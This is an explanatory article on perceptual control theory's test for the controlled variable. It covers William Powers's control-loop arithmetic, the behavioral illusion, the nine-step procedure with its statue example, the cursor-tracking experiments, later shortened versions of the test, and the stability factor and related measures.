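# The test for the controlled variable: an experimental method for finding a system's goals

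## Control loops and why actions do not show goals

The test for the controlled variable is an experimental procedure for finding which goal, if any, a system's behavior serves. The system can be a person, an animal or a machine. The experimenter picks a variable the system might be holding steady, such as the temperature of a room or the gap between two cars, disturbs it, and watches whether the system counteracts the disturbance. The procedure comes from perceptual control theory (PCT), which the American medical physicist William T. Powers (1926–2013) developed from the 1950s on. According to PCT, organisms act to keep their perceptions at values they specify themselves.

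Watching a system that controls something, without experimenting on it, is a poor way to find its goals because of how a control loop operates.

### Where the theory came from

In *Living Control Systems*, a 1989 collection of papers, Powers recalls that he learned to repair control systems during the Second World War and in 1952 read Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* and W. Ross Ashby's *Design for a Brain*. Both are founding books of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In 1953 Powers began work on a control theory of behavior with the physicist R. K. Clark at a veterans' hospital in Chicago, and the clinical psychologist R. L. McFarland soon joined them. The three published "A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior" in 1960, but it drew little response. Powers set out the theory at length in a 1973 book, *Behavior: The Control of Perception*.

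The theory's account of control does not come only from machines, because people did the controlling first. Powers describes an engineer who stands all day with one hand on a valve wheel, keeping a steam gauge at 327 pounds per square inch while the factory's demand for steam goes up and down. To automate this job, a designer needs a sensor for the pressure and a motor for the valve. The designer also needs something to represent the right pressure, which the engineer had kept in mind, since the gauge shows only the present one. In the machine, a voltage called the reference signal does this. A circuit compares it with the sensor's voltage, and the difference drives the motor.

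Powers (1978) argues that psychologists lost track of this reference signal. *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* lists four mistakes that kept cybernetics from changing psychology, and the most concrete concerns a diagram in Wiener's book. In the diagram, an arrow labeled "input" enters from the left and meets a feedback arrow at a subtractor. The difference drives the rest of the system, and an "output" leaves on the right. The "input" arrow is the reference signal, but a psychologist reads the word as a stimulus, something that reaches the senses. Engineers draw the reference as an input because the user of an artificial control system sets it from outside, by turning a dial. Organisms have no such dial, and their sensory inputs belong at the other end of the diagram, where the feedback path branches off from the output. The diagram also leaves out disturbances. Anyone who mistakes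 the reference for a stimulus will see the system as a stimulus-response device with some feedback attached.

The disagreement about where to put the reference has persisted. In *The Study of Living Control Systems*, Marken contrasts PCT with manual control theory, which developed after the war around tasks such as flying airplanes. Both use the same mathematics, but manual control theory places the reference and the error in the environment, where the experimenter can see them, while PCT places them inside the person. A small experiment by Powers supports PCT's placement. People could hold a moving cursor on a center mark, and they did just as well holding it at "some other position" that they chose themselves and that neither the apparatus nor the experimenter had set.

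### Once round the loop

In the 1973 book, Powers included a demonstration of a control loop that uses two rubber bands knotted together. The experimenter holds one end and a participant holds the other, over a surface marked with a dot. The participant tries to keep the knot over the dot while the experimenter slowly moves their end around.

The controlled variable is the knot's position relative to the dot. The participant's eyes and brain turn that position into a perceptual signal, which PCT takes to be some neural quantity that varies as the position does. A reference signal, also inside the participant, specifies how the knot and dot should look. The difference between the two signals is the error signal, which drives the muscles that move the hand. The hand's position is the output. As the hand moves, it stretches the near rubber band, which pulls on the knot and closes the loop. This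 band is the feedback path. The experimenter's hand, which is outside the loop, pulls on the same knot through the far band, and this pull is the disturbance.

This loop has negative feedback, which means an error produces output that shrinks the error. With positive feedback, the hand would drag the knot further off.

Nothing in the loop senses the disturbance. A participant can do the task when a card hides the experimenter's hand, but fails with closed eyes. The error drives the participant's hand until hardly any error remains, without anything in the loop calculating how far the hand has to go. Kennaway (2013) explains in *When causation does not imply correlation* why the more obvious design, measuring the disturbances and computing an output to offset them, does poorly by itself. The system would not correct for disturbances it failed to measure or for inaccuracies in its model of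 the environment.

### The arithmetic of control

Let *q* be the controlled variable as the system senses it, *r* the reference value, *o* the output and *d* the disturbance, all in the same units. The simplest loop needs two equations:

*o* = *G*(*r* − *q*)

*q* = *o* + *d*

The first describes the system, which produces output in proportion to the error. The second describes the environment, where output and disturbance add up. *G* is the size of the loop gain, so an error of one unit comes back round the loop as *G* units of correction. Both equations hold at once. Putting the first into the second gives *q* = *G*(*r* − *q*) + *d*, and collecting the terms in *q* gives the steady state:

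*q* = (*Gr* + *d*)/(1 + *G*)

Since *o* = *q* − *d*, the output settles at *o* = *G*(*r* − *d*)/(1 + *G*).

If *G* = 30 and *r* = 0, a disturbance of 31 units would move *q* by 31 without control. With control, *q* = 31/31 = 1, because the system's output of −30 cancels all but one unit of the disturbance. A gain of 30 is realistic for people, since Powers estimated at least that much for most practiced participants in tracking tasks. (Powers writes it as −30 because the feedback is negative.)

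The same disturbance has these effects at other gains:

| Loop gain *G* | Controlled variable *q* | Output *o* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 0 |
| 1 | 15.5 | −15.5 |
| 10 | 2.8 | −28.2 |
| 30 | 1.0 | −30.0 |
| 60 | 0.5 | −30.5 |

Doubling how strongly the system reacts to an error, from 30 to 60, halves the error but barely changes the action, because the action was already about as large as it needed to be to counter the disturbance.

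Calculating the loop one event at a time can give badly wrong results. The disturbance puts *q* at 31. The first equation then gives an output of −930, which moves *q* to −899, which gives an output of +26,970, and the swings keep growing. Real loops don't do this, because muscles and motors take time to move. Powers corrected the step-by-step calculation by moving the output only a fraction *K* of the way to its computed value at each step. With *K* = 1/(1 + *G*), here 1/31, the output goes straight to −30 and stays there. Any positive fraction below 2/(1 + *G*) gets there eventually, and above that limit the oscillations grow. So describing behavior as a chain of stimulus, response, new stimulus and new response can sound right and still give the wrong numbers. Without the slowing factor, the chain settles only for gains below 1, which are too weak for good control.

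For large *G* the two solutions simplify to *q* ≈ *r* and *o* ≈ *r* − *d*. The reference value fixes the input, but the output also depends on the disturbances. This is what Powers meant by saying that behavior is the control of perception. In a control loop the action must remain free to vary, although in everyday speech we say that a person controls their actions. A driver who controlled the angle of the steering wheel instead of the car's position on the road would soon drive off it.

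It follows that a record of someone's actions is mostly a record of the disturbances they met.

### What people see when they watch

Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, tested how well observers can infer a person's goal from watching what the person does. They showed people a 32-second video of the rubber-band demonstration and asked them to guess what instruction the person on the left was following. Both performers in the video held pens that left traces on a whiteboard. The person on the left had been told to keep the knot over the dot.

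In the first study, with about a hundred visitors to university open days, nobody guessed what the participant was doing. The second study ran online, and its description of the video mentioned the knot. Of the 203 respondents who had not seen the demonstration before, 26 (13 percent) gave the right answer. Wrong guesses in the two studies included drawing a horse, a map of Crete and two kangaroos boxing. Other viewers thought the participant was copying the experimenter or doing the opposite. When the researchers told people the answer and had them watch again, most rated it as likely to be correct.

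In the third study, the researchers told 40 people to watch the knot and 39 to watch the participant's pen. Five of the knot-watchers and four of the pen-watchers found the answer. Willett and colleagues conclude that inattention does not explain the failure, which is a little stronger than the data allow. On a scale from 0 to 10, the knot-watchers rated the time they spent looking at the knot at only 4.8, compared with 4.3 for the pen. With so few successes in either group, the study could also easily miss a moderate effect. All three studies used the same clip, in which the pen leaves a conspicuous drawing and the knot does almost nothing. Still, it is hard to dispute that most viewers failed to find the answer.

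The drawing was a by-product. Willett and colleagues built a computer model with two control loops, one each for the knot's horizontal and vertical position, and gave it only the experimenter's pen movements as a disturbance. After they adjusted its six parameters, the model's pen movements correlated at .98 with the participant's, with a typical error of about 3 percent of the range. The model also traced the "kangaroos", although it contained no reference for a picture.

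The model also fit best when its reference for the knot lay some way to the side of the dot, an offset the researchers had not built in. With the reference exactly on the dot, the error was more than twice as large. Their explanation is that the participant looked at the board from an angle, so parallax made the knot appear to cover the dot when it was actually off to one side. If so, the participant was controlling the view of the knot, not its measured position. The researchers reached this explanation after seeing the data, but it is what one would expect from PCT.

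The .98 cannot establish whether the participant was controlling the knot or mirroring the experimenter's hand. Good control of the knot makes the participant's hand a near mirror image of the experimenter's, so a model built to mirror the experimenter's hand would fit the same video nearly as well. Viewers who guessed "do the opposite" described the movements accurately but got the goal wrong, which we can tell only because the participant was following a known instruction. With an animal, or a person whose instructions are unknown, the recording alone would leave both possibilities open.

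### The cursor that seems not to matter

Viewers who rely on their eyes fail, and the simplest tracking experiment in Powers's 1978 article suggests that a researcher with precise measurements would do no better.

A participant holds a stick that moves a bar of light up and down on a screen, and tries to keep the bar level with a row of dots. Sixty times a second, a computer sets the bar's position to the sum of the stick's position and a slowly changing random number. This number is the disturbance, and the participant can sense it only through the bar. Powers used a number generator that would repeat only after 37,000 hours, because a critic had suggested that people were memorizing the sine waves used in earlier experiments.

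Practiced participants kept the bar near its reference position, with a root-mean-square error of about 2 percent of full scale, while the handle traced a mirror image of the disturbance. In this experiment and the later ones in the series, the correlation between handle and disturbance was normally above .99 in absolute value, and the correlation between handle and controlled cursor was normally below .1.

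The number hidden in the computer can affect the hand only through the cursor, which the participant watches throughout. But a researcher who knew nothing about control would wrongly conclude from these figures that the cursor is irrelevant to the hand's movements and that the hidden number causes nearly all of them.

Kennaway explains the low correlation with a controller whose output changes at a rate proportional to the error. (Powers's tracking data pointed to something similar in people.) The steady-state algebra alone would give a perfect correlation, since with *r* = 0 it makes the output exactly −*G* times *q*. In Kennaway's loop, with a constant reference of zero, *q* is instead proportional to the output's rate of change. Over a long run, a quantity that stays within bounds has no correlation with its own rate of change, because the average product of *x* and its rate of change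 over a time *T* is (*x*(*T*)² − *x*(0)²)/2*T*, which shrinks toward zero as *T* grows. Informally, the output passes through each of its values about as often on the way up as on the way down.

Kennaway simulated this loop for 1,000 seconds with a smoothly varying random disturbance. The output and the disturbance had a correlation of −0.999, although neither directly affects the other. The controlled variable has a direct causal link to both, but its correlation was only 0.002 with the output and 0.043 with the disturbance. Both values are indistinguishable from zero for signals that vary so slowly.

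This is a problem for statistical methods that infer causes from observational data. Many of them assume "faithfulness", roughly the principle that causally connected variables will be correlated unless the structure of the causal connections itself rules that out. A control system constantly cancels the effects of disturbances, and neither a longer recording nor a modest change in the parameters will remove this cancellation. The usual defense of faithfulness, that an exact cancellation would be a freak coincidence, therefore fails for control systems. Measuring most of the disturbances doesn't help much either. In another simulation, Kennaway left a tenth of the disturbance's variance unmeasured. The output plus the measured disturbance should then have been close to the controlled variable, but the two correlated at only 0.13, because the unmeasured tenth was still far larger than the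 small variations remaining in the controlled variable.

The strong correlation between output and disturbance disappeared when Kennaway made the disturbances vary much faster than the loop could respond.

### The behavioral illusion

Powers showed that when a researcher varies something in the environment and behavior follows it along a smooth, repeatable curve, the curve may describe the environment rather than the organism. He called this a behavioral illusion, since the researcher would naturally take the curve to describe the organism.

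The derivation is short. Let the output affect the controlled variable through a feedback path *g*, and the disturbance affect it through some physical link *h*, so that *q* = *g*(*o*) + *h*(*d*). Good control keeps *q* close to *r*. Therefore *g*(*o*) ≈ *r* − *h*(*d*), and

*o* ≈ *g*⁻¹(*r* − *h*(*d*))

where *g*⁻¹ is the inverse of the feedback path. Whatever function turns the organism's input into its output has dropped out. If there were no feedback, and the organism merely responded to a stimulus through some function *f*, the result would be *o* = *f*(*h*(*d*)). The two formulas have the same shape, and an experimenter who assumes the second will read *g*⁻¹ as if it were *f*.

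The participant's hand mirrors the experimenter's, moving just as far, because the two rubber bands are alike. If the participant's band is replaced with a stiffer one, the hand will move less, though nothing about the participant has changed.

Powers's own example is a bird whose eyes cannot turn in its head. As a bug moves past, the bird turns its head to follow it very accurately. The head turns in proportion to the bug's movement because of geometry, since turning the head shifts the bug's image on the retina exactly as much as the bug's movement does, in the opposite direction. The relation would still be linear if the bird's nervous system were quite irregular, provided that the loop gain stayed high. The conventional explanation is that the image moves across the retina and triggers a finely calibrated turn, but if the head follows the bug perfectly, the image stays still and there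 is no movement to trigger the turn.

Powers then produced the illusion on purpose in a version of the cursor task. The computer passed the handle's position through a cubic function, so that the handle had a third as much effect near the center of the screen as at the edges. Participants kept the cursor as steady as before, and most noticed nothing different. But the plot of handle position against disturbance was now a curve that followed the inverse of the programmed function. In a harder version, the handle worked backward near the center, which made the feedback there positive. A few people complained that the handle was broken. They learned to jump across this region to where the feedback was negative again, and everywhere else their movements matched the predicted inverse.

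Powers concluded from results like these that "the very basis of experimental psychology breaks down", but the algebra supports a narrower conclusion. The organism's properties drop out of the formula only when the loop gain is high. At a gain of 1, in the table above, the output cancels only half the disturbance, and the size of the response depends heavily on the system's own properties. The illusion also occurs only if what the experimenter varies disturbs a variable that the organism controls. Powers gives reasons to think this is common, but a handful of tracking tasks with practiced participants cannot show how common it is.

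Kennaway gives a household example of the same mistake. A lighted candle next to a room thermostat makes the rest of the room colder. Someone who has found the furnace but not the thermostat will notice that the furnace runs less whenever the candle is there, and may look for the part of the furnace that detects candles. The furnace has no such part. The thermostat senses only its own temperature, so it responds to a candle in the same way as to a crowd of people or a warm day.

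Measuring the temperature at the thermostat itself would help this person find the system's goal. A candle that close should heat the thermostat, but the thermostat hardly warms. When someone deliberately disturbs a variable in a way that should clearly change it, and it stays the same, something must be counteracting the disturbance. The test for the controlled variable turns this observation into a nine-step method.

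## The steps of the test

Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, set out the nine steps for readers of *BYTE*, a magazine for home-computer hobbyists. The article came with a program listing, so that readers could run the experiment on other people. Powers called the test "the nearest approach I know of to mind reading". In outline, the experimenter does the following:

1. Define a variable.
2. Disturb it directly, by various amounts and in various directions.
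3. Predict what the disturbances would do to the variable if no control system were acting.
4. Measure what they actually do.
5. If the actual effect is about the same as the predicted one, stop. No control system has turned up.
6. If the actual effect is markedly smaller, find out what opposes the disturbance, and check that the opposition comes from systematic changes in some other variable. These changes may be the output of a control system.
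7. Look for a way in which the system could sense the variable. If there is none, stop.
8. Block that sensor. If control continues, it was the wrong sensor. If no sensor turns out to be the right one, stop.
9. If the variable has passed every step, conclude that it is a controlled variable and that its present state is the reference value.

Stopping at step 7 or 8 means "not proven". Powers does not take it as evidence that nothing controls the variable.

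Powers lists the disturbance before the prediction, but predicting first is safer because the result then cannot influence the prediction. He predicts first himself in the example that introduces the list.

### The statue

In the example, the variable is a life-size statue's angle from the vertical. Ordinary mechanics predicts that a hard enough push will tilt the statue and may topple it. The experimenter pushes, and the statue hardly moves.

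So far, the experimenter knows only that the prediction was wrong. An iron rod may run from the base up the statue's back. In that case nothing is controlling the statue, and the prediction failed because it ignored the rod's stiffness. A corrected prediction would agree with the measurement and end the test at step 5. Many objects resist pushes passively, so a small effect by itself is weak evidence of control.

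Suppose there is no rod, but the base moves. When the experimenter pushes the statue east, the base tilts west. This puts the point of support east of the statue's center of gravity, so the statue's weight opposes the push. If the base always tilts just enough to offset the push, whatever the push's size and direction, the opposition is systematic. The experimenter has probably found the output of a control system and the path by which that output affects the statue.

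The moving base rules out a simple brace, but it does not show that anything senses the statue's angle. A designer could produce the same movements with pressure pads that measure each push and a computer that calculates the tilt needed to offset it.

Wires from the motors under the base lead to a black box a few yards away. The box may be the rest of the control system, but the experimenter still has to find out what it senses. People judge a statue's tilt by eye, so the experimenter looks for an electronic eye and finds a photocell on a stand. When the experimenter covers the photocell, some floodlights come on, but the statue resists the next push as firmly as before, so the photocell is not what senses the tilt. An experimenter who stopped at step 7, before covering the photocell, would have wrongly reported that the system senses the tilt with it.

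The experimenter searches more carefully and finds that the base contains four strain gauges, which measure how much a material deforms under load. Together, the gauges show where the statue's force on the base is centered, and wires connect them to the black box. Once the experimenter disconnects the wires, pushing the statue tilts it. An angry groundskeeper then leaps out of the bushes and arrests the experimenter. Powers suggests that the experimenter may have discovered another control system.

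Disconnecting the gauges also checks the prediction from step 3. With control gone, the push should tilt the statue as far as mechanics predicts. If the statue tilts only half as far, the experimenter has probably overlooked some passive support.

A groundskeeper who quietly steadied the statue could have ruined the experiment. The statue would have kept resisting after the sensors were disconnected, and the experimenter would have wrongly ruled them out.

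The experimenter first took the statue's angle to be the controlled variable, but the strain gauges sense the center of thrust. A control system can control only what it senses, so the center of thrust is the better description of the controlled variable, and the angle is merely related to it. According to Powers, the reason to find the sensors is that they may sense something other than the variable first proposed.

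Once the experimenter has identified the controlled variable, they can easily read its reference value from its present state, with a small error if the loop gain is limited.

### Choosing a variable

The variable has to be something that can vary, which rules out the existence of the planet Jupiter. An object is not a variable, but its properties can be. A driver controls a car's speed or direction, and other people may control its price, its color or the flatness of its tires. Marken (2021), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, a chapter of *The Study of Living Control Systems*, adds that the definition must be precise enough to predict how disturbances would affect the variable if nothing controlled it. For example, a researcher could test "the distance to the car in front" but not "driving considerately", which is too vague to allow such predictions.

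The experimenter does not need to know beforehand where the control system is, or whether there is one. But the nine steps are only a way to check guesses, which have to come from watching the system and thinking about what it might be doing.

The system's output must also be able to affect the variable. In the experiment that Powers programmed for *BYTE*, three cursors appear on a screen, one above another, and each can move left and right. The participant chooses one of them and uses a handle to hold it still. If *H* is the handle's position and *D*₁, *D*₂ and *D*₃ are three separate disturbances, the program places the cursors at

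*C*₁ = *D*₁ + *H*

*C*₂ = *D*₂ − *H*

*C*₃ = *D*₃ + *H*

The handle therefore moves the middle cursor in the opposite direction from the other two. Participants can also control relationships between the cursors, such as keeping two of them level with each other or all three in a straight line. The equations show which of these the handle can affect, and how it would have to move to keep each one at zero:

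| Variable | Its value | Handle position that keeps it at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Top cursor | *D*₁ + *H* | −*D*₁ |
| Middle cursor | *D*₂ − *H* | *D*₂ |
| Bottom cursor | *D*₃ + *H* | −*D*₃ |
| Middle minus top | *D*₂ − *D*₁ − 2*H* | (*D*₂ − *D*₁)/2 |
| Bottom minus top | *D*₃ − *D*₁ | none |
| Bend in the line of three (*C*₁ + *C*₃ − 2*C*₂) | *D*₁ + *D*₃ − 2*D*₂ + 4*H* | (2*D*₂ − *D*₁ − *D*₃)/4 |

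The handle moves the top and bottom cursors by the same amount, so it cannot change the distance between them. The experimenter can therefore rule out that distance as the controlled variable without running a trial.

Now suppose a participant secretly decides to keep the top and middle cursors level with each other. Both will then move together, following the average of their two disturbances. An experimenter who tests only the top cursor will find that it moves somewhat less than predicted. If the two disturbances are independent and equally large, the cursor's variance will be half of what it would be with the handle held still. Someone eager to find control might accept that as a pass. But Powers requires a markedly smaller effect, and the difference between the two cursors, which hardly varies at all, fits that description far better. (His stability factor, which compares expected with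 observed variance, puts a number on this.)

### Choosing a disturbance

The experimenter should push the statue from the front, back and sides, both gently and hard. A single push from the front is not enough, because a wall behind the statue would stop it as well as any control system could. A control system should oppose each push with about as much force as is needed to cancel it.

The disturbance should also be unpredictable, so that participants cannot memorize it. In the *BYTE* program, the top cursor's disturbance is a sine wave and the bottom cursor's is a triangular wave, and both are the same on every run. Only the middle cursor has a random disturbance, which the program generates anew each time. The middle cursor therefore gives the cleanest test, and Powers reports that most people choose it on their first try.

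The system must be able to oppose the disturbance. Mansell and Huddy (2020), in *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery*, use the term "insuperable" for disturbances beyond a person's control, such as the death of a relative. A person may have been controlling a variable even though such a disturbance changed it, so the experimenter would be wrong to reject the variable on that basis.

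The speed of the disturbance also matters. Engineering psychologists often use rapid disturbances in tracking tasks to find the limits of performance. Powers used slow, smooth ones so that everyone could control the cursor almost perfectly after a little practice. A disturbance is too weak to be useful if its predicted effect is no larger than the variable's ordinary fluctuations.

Ideally, the system can detect the disturbance only through its effect on the variable. Powers imagines adding an on-screen mark that moves to show the size of the disturbance. The participant could ignore the mark and control the cursor as before, but could also learn to move the handle by watching only the mark. Hiding the disturbance rules out the second strategy.

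### Finding the output and blocking the sensor

In the cursor experiment, the output is easy to find because there is only one handle. The program records the handle's position 250 times in a run of about a minute, then plots the handle, the disturbance and the cursor together for each of the three cursors. For the controlled cursor, the handle's plot mirrors the disturbance's, as step 6 requires. The plots for the other two show no clear pattern. Those cursors generally wander more than they would if nobody touched the handle, because the handle's movements add to their own disturbances.

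To block the sensor, the experimenter covers one of the three cursors with a strip of cardboard. If the participant has been holding that cursor still, it should start to wander. Covering either of the others should make no difference. This step also detects a participant who has memorized the disturbance or is using another clue to it, because that participant would keep canceling the disturbance with the handle after the cursor was covered.

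Powers's rule for step 8, that the experimenter has blocked the wrong sensor if control continues, can fail when a system has spare sensors. If the statue had a tilt sensor as well as strain gauges, and either was enough to keep it upright, it would stay upright when either was blocked, and both would seem irrelevant. The experimenter would have to block both at once.

Control can also disappear for reasons other than the loss of sensory input. Cutting the wires to the strain gauges might also cut the power to the motors, and a person who can no longer see the cursor might stop trying. It is therefore worth checking that the system can still act while the sensor is blocked, and that control returns when the sensor is unblocked.

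### Shorter versions

Later writers on PCT often describe a shorter procedure. In the collection *Doing Research on Purpose*, Marken (2014) gives a five-step version that he credits to the psychologist Philip Runkel. The researcher guesses which variable the system controls, applies disturbances that should change that variable if the system isn't controlling it, and measures how much it actually changes. If it changes about as much as expected without control, the researcher tries another guess. If none of the disturbances has the expected effect, the researcher accepts the guess.

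This version keeps the first five of Powers's steps, then goes straight to the conclusion without finding the output or finding and blocking the sensor. After a wrong guess, the researcher tries again, whereas in Powers's list the researcher stops.

Marken demonstrates the method with an online animation in which three cars travel behind a sports car. Only one is following it, by controlling its distance from the sports car. The other two happen to be taking the same route at the same speed. When the user steers the sports car off its route with the mouse, the follower stays behind it and the other two carry on as before. This short version of the test is enough here because the program allows no other explanation, but on a real road a car being towed by the sports car would also pass.

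The missing steps matter more in an example from Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*. A beaver building a dam might be controlling the noise of flowing water, with silence as its reference value. To test this, an experimenter could amplify the sound through a loudspeaker near the beaver. If the beaver piled material around the loudspeaker until the noise was gone, and also counteracted other disturbances to the noise level, the experimenter could tentatively conclude that it controls that level. Nobody had done this test systematically when Marken wrote. A beaver that behaved this way might still be reacting to ground vibrations or to the sight of a strange object. Temporarily blocking its hearing, as in step 8, would help to show whether it was responding to the sound.

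The summary of Marken's 2021 chapter also describes the test as forming a precise hypothesis and then looking for disturbances that lack their expected effect, and it does not mention a sensor. In a blog post from the same year, Marken gives an everyday version, in which a mother tries to find out whether her crying baby wants to be fed, cleaned or comforted. She doesn't need to disturb anything because the baby is already unhappy about something, so she can try each remedy and see whether the crying stops.

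The clinical literature also has short versions of the test. In *To Mix or Not To Mix*, Carey, Huddy and Griffiths (2019) describe forming a hypothesis, disturbing the variable and watching whether the person removes the effect. They propose doing this in interviews, using questions as the disturbances. If the person "pushes back" against a question, the interviewer can be more confident about the hypothesis. Carey and colleagues warn against excessive disturbances, which could upset people or make them withdraw.

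The missing steps would be hard to restore in an interview. An interviewer has no obvious way to block a person's perception of, say, their own independence. Even step 3 is difficult, because the interviewer would have to predict how much a question would change that perception if the person did nothing to defend it.

Mansell and Huddy keep more of the original procedure. In their version, the researcher works out what the participant can perceive, identifies or provides a means of control, and identifies or manipulates the disturbances. The design of the experiment therefore covers both sensing and output, but it has no step for blocking the sensor.

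The shorter versions probably come partly from laboratory practice. Marken points out that laboratory tests typically use tracking tasks, in which researchers can easily identify and monitor all the variables. Someone who has programmed such a task already knows that the handle moves the cursor and that the disturbance can be seen only through its effect on the cursor. They did much of the work of the missing steps when they built the task. A researcher studying a wild animal, or a machine that someone else built, doesn't start with this knowledge. If they use the short version, they are like someone who has pushed the statue and felt it resist, but has not yet looked behind it for a rod.

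## Measuring whether a variable is controlled

A variable remains a candidate under the nine steps if disturbances affect it "markedly" less than predicted. Powers did not give a number for "markedly" in the *BYTE* article, where the plots made the answer obvious. He had already published a way to calculate one in his 1978 article, along with a larger version of the cursor experiment.

### One handle, four cursors

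In this version, Powers put four cursors side by side, each moving up and down under its own random disturbance. The handle moved all four by equal amounts, the first and third in one direction and the second and fourth in the other. The participant again picked one cursor to hold steady.

The chosen cursor stayed near its reference position while the other three wandered. The participant could see all four cursors, and every movement of the handle affected all four, so an observer cannot identify the goal from what the participant saw or how the hand moved. Covering the chosen cursor ended control, but covering any or all of the others made no difference.

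With four cursors, a glance at the plots is enough to find the controlled one. Powers wanted a statistic for natural settings, where behavior has many effects and any of them might be intended.

### The stability factor

The statistic is the stability factor:

*S* = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance)

The observed variance is the average squared distance of the cursor from its mean position during the run. The expected variance is the variance the cursor's position would have if the handle and the disturbance moved independently. Variances of independent influences add, so the experimenter calculates the expected variance by adding the variances that the disturbance and the recorded handle movements would each cause alone.

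If each disturbance and the handle have a standard deviation of 10 units, the expected variance of every cursor is 100 + 100 = 200. If the controlled cursor has a standard deviation of only 2, its observed variance is 4, and *S* = 1 − √50, or about −6. If another cursor has an observed variance of 200, its *S* is 0.

A negative *S* means that the behavior stabilizes the variable, and a positive *S* means that the behavior destabilizes it, as positive feedback would. In the experiments, Powers typically found values between −4 and −9 for the controlled cursor. Values for the other cursors ranged from −1 to +1 in short runs and were close to 0 in ten-minute runs.

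The expected variance must include the handle's effect. In the example, the handle movements double the variance of an uncontrolled cursor, so an experimenter who left them out of the calculation might conclude that the participant was trying to shake that cursor. Including them gives an *S* of 0, which is correct because their effect on that cursor is a side effect.

The formula also has a close link to the mirror-image plots. The observed variance differs from the expected variance only when the handle's effect on the cursor is correlated with the disturbance. If the two have equal variances and a correlation of *ρ*, then

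*S* = 1 − 1/√(1 + *ρ*)

The controlled cursor in the example requires a correlation of −.98, and *S* values of −4 and −9 correspond to correlations of −.96 and −.99. A handle that perfectly copied the disturbance would give an *S* of only 0.29, and unequal variances would lower this maximum. The +1 that Powers gives for uncontrolled cursors is therefore impossible under his formula, and he was probably speaking loosely.

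A strongly negative *S* is evidence of opposition, not of sensing, so Powers still required the experimenter to check the sensor.

### Other measures

Tracking researchers often report the root-mean-square error, which measures how far the cursor typically is from where it should be. This error is a good measure of control only if the experimenter already knows the reference value. Marken's *Nature of Control* (2014), an online tracking task, displays it beside a "Stability" score, the ratio of expected to observed variation. Someone who deliberately holds the cursor 100 pixels to the right of the target gets a high Stability score despite a large error, which suggests poor control. The ratio is the better guide here because it depends on how much the cursor moves, not on where the person chooses to keep it.

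In this ratio, "expected" instead means the variance that would occur if the person did nothing. The ratio is 100/4 = 25 for the controlled cursor in the example, and a ratio of 1 means no control. Some researchers take the logarithm of the ratio (or, equivalently, the negative logarithm of observed over expected variance), which here is 1.4 in base 10. On this scale, zero means no control and each additional unit means a tenfold reduction in variance. Unlike *S*, the logarithm is equally far from zero whether the variance is halved or doubled.

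All of these can be compared with loop gain. In the simple steady-state loop with a constant reference, control divides the standard deviation of the variable by 1 + *G*, and substituting the loop's output into the stability factor gives *S* = 1 − √(*G*² + (1 + *G*)²). For a disturbance with a standard deviation of 10:

| Loop gain *G* | Standard deviation of the variable | *S* | Variance ratio (if the system did nothing / observed) | Logarithm of the ratio |
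|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | −1.2 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −4.0 | 16 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.9 | −13.9 | 121 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 0.3 | −42.1 | 961 | 3.0 |

According to this table, values of *S* from −4 to −9 should come from people with loop gains of about 3 to 6.5. Yet Powers estimated gains of at least 30 by fitting a simulation to tracking data. The difference is probably because the steady-state formula attributes all of the cursor's remaining movement to limited gain, when some of it comes from hands being slow and a little unsteady. One of Powers's simulations contained about 2 percent random noise, which is as large as the whole tracking error of a practiced participant. An experimenter who reads the gain directly from *S* will therefore tend to underestimate it.

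Fitting a model can separate these influences. In *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity*, Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017) had 20 adults follow a moving target with a joystick for 45 one-minute runs each. The last 15 runs took place at least a week after the rest. For each run, a program adjusted a simulated control system until its cursor moved as much like the person's as possible. The simulation's four adjustable numbers were the gain, the delay before an error affects the output, a damping constant that makes the output decay, and the reference value.

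The estimates were consistent from run to run. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, ranged from .88 for damping to .98 for gain. But the fit was not very sensitive to the estimates. In the final session, models fitted to a person's own earlier runs missed that person's cursor by an average of 1.82 percent of the target's range, while models fitted to other people missed it by 1.91 percent. The difference was statistically reliable but tiny, so a close fit is weak evidence that the estimates are right. The method also assumes which variable the person controls and measures how well they control it.

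Variance makes sense only for variables with a numerical scale. Entropy, which measures how widely and evenly something is spread over its possible states, also works for categories, such as which room an animal is in. *Skilled motor control implies a low entropy of states* (2021) reports an experiment in which people balanced simulated or physical inverted pendulums of several lengths.

The better people performed, the less the pendulum's state varied and the more their actions varied. PCT predicts this pattern, whereas a theory that treats skill as routine would predict that actions become more uniform with practice.

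Outside the laboratory, an experimenter often cannot measure the disturbances and so cannot calculate an expected variance. *DEMO1*, a teaching program by Powers (1990), avoids this problem in a task where the handle moves three cursors equally and in the same direction. After each run, the computer correlates the handle's position with each cursor's and picks the cursor with the lowest correlation as the controlled one. Powers reports that it always picks correctly. An uncontrolled cursor moves with both the handle and its own disturbance, so its correlation with the handle is about .7 if the two effects are equally large. The controlled cursor's correlation is close to zero.

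This method can only rank candidates, so the computer would pick a cursor even if the participant had waved the handle at random. A spot on the screen that the handle did not move would also have a correlation near zero, so the experimenter has to know beforehand that the output affects every candidate.

### Run length and the threshold

Short runs give unreliable results because a slow disturbance has few independent values in a short time. Powers limited his disturbances to about 0.2 cycles per second. Such a signal has roughly 24 independent values in a minute (twice the bandwidth times the duration) and about 240 in ten minutes, however often the computer samples it. With only 24, the handle and an unrelated disturbance can move in opposite directions by chance for much of the run.

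An uncontrolled cursor would reach an *S* of −1 by luck only if that accidental correlation were −.75. In a one-minute run, accidental correlations should typically be about .2, which shifts *S* by only about 0.1. The −1 was therefore probably an extreme case, unless the disturbances were even smoother than the stated bandwidth suggests.

Powers interpreted *S* values from −4 to −9 as odds of thousands to one up to billions to one in favor of a control system. He did not explain the calculation. Since *S* can go far below zero but hardly above it, odds based on a bell curve would be unreliable.

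A safer way to set a threshold is to pair the handle record from one run with the disturbance records from other runs. The participant cannot have been opposing those disturbances, so any negative *S* must be due to chance. The experimenter can calculate *S* for many such pairs and set the threshold at a value that only, say, one pair in a thousand reaches.

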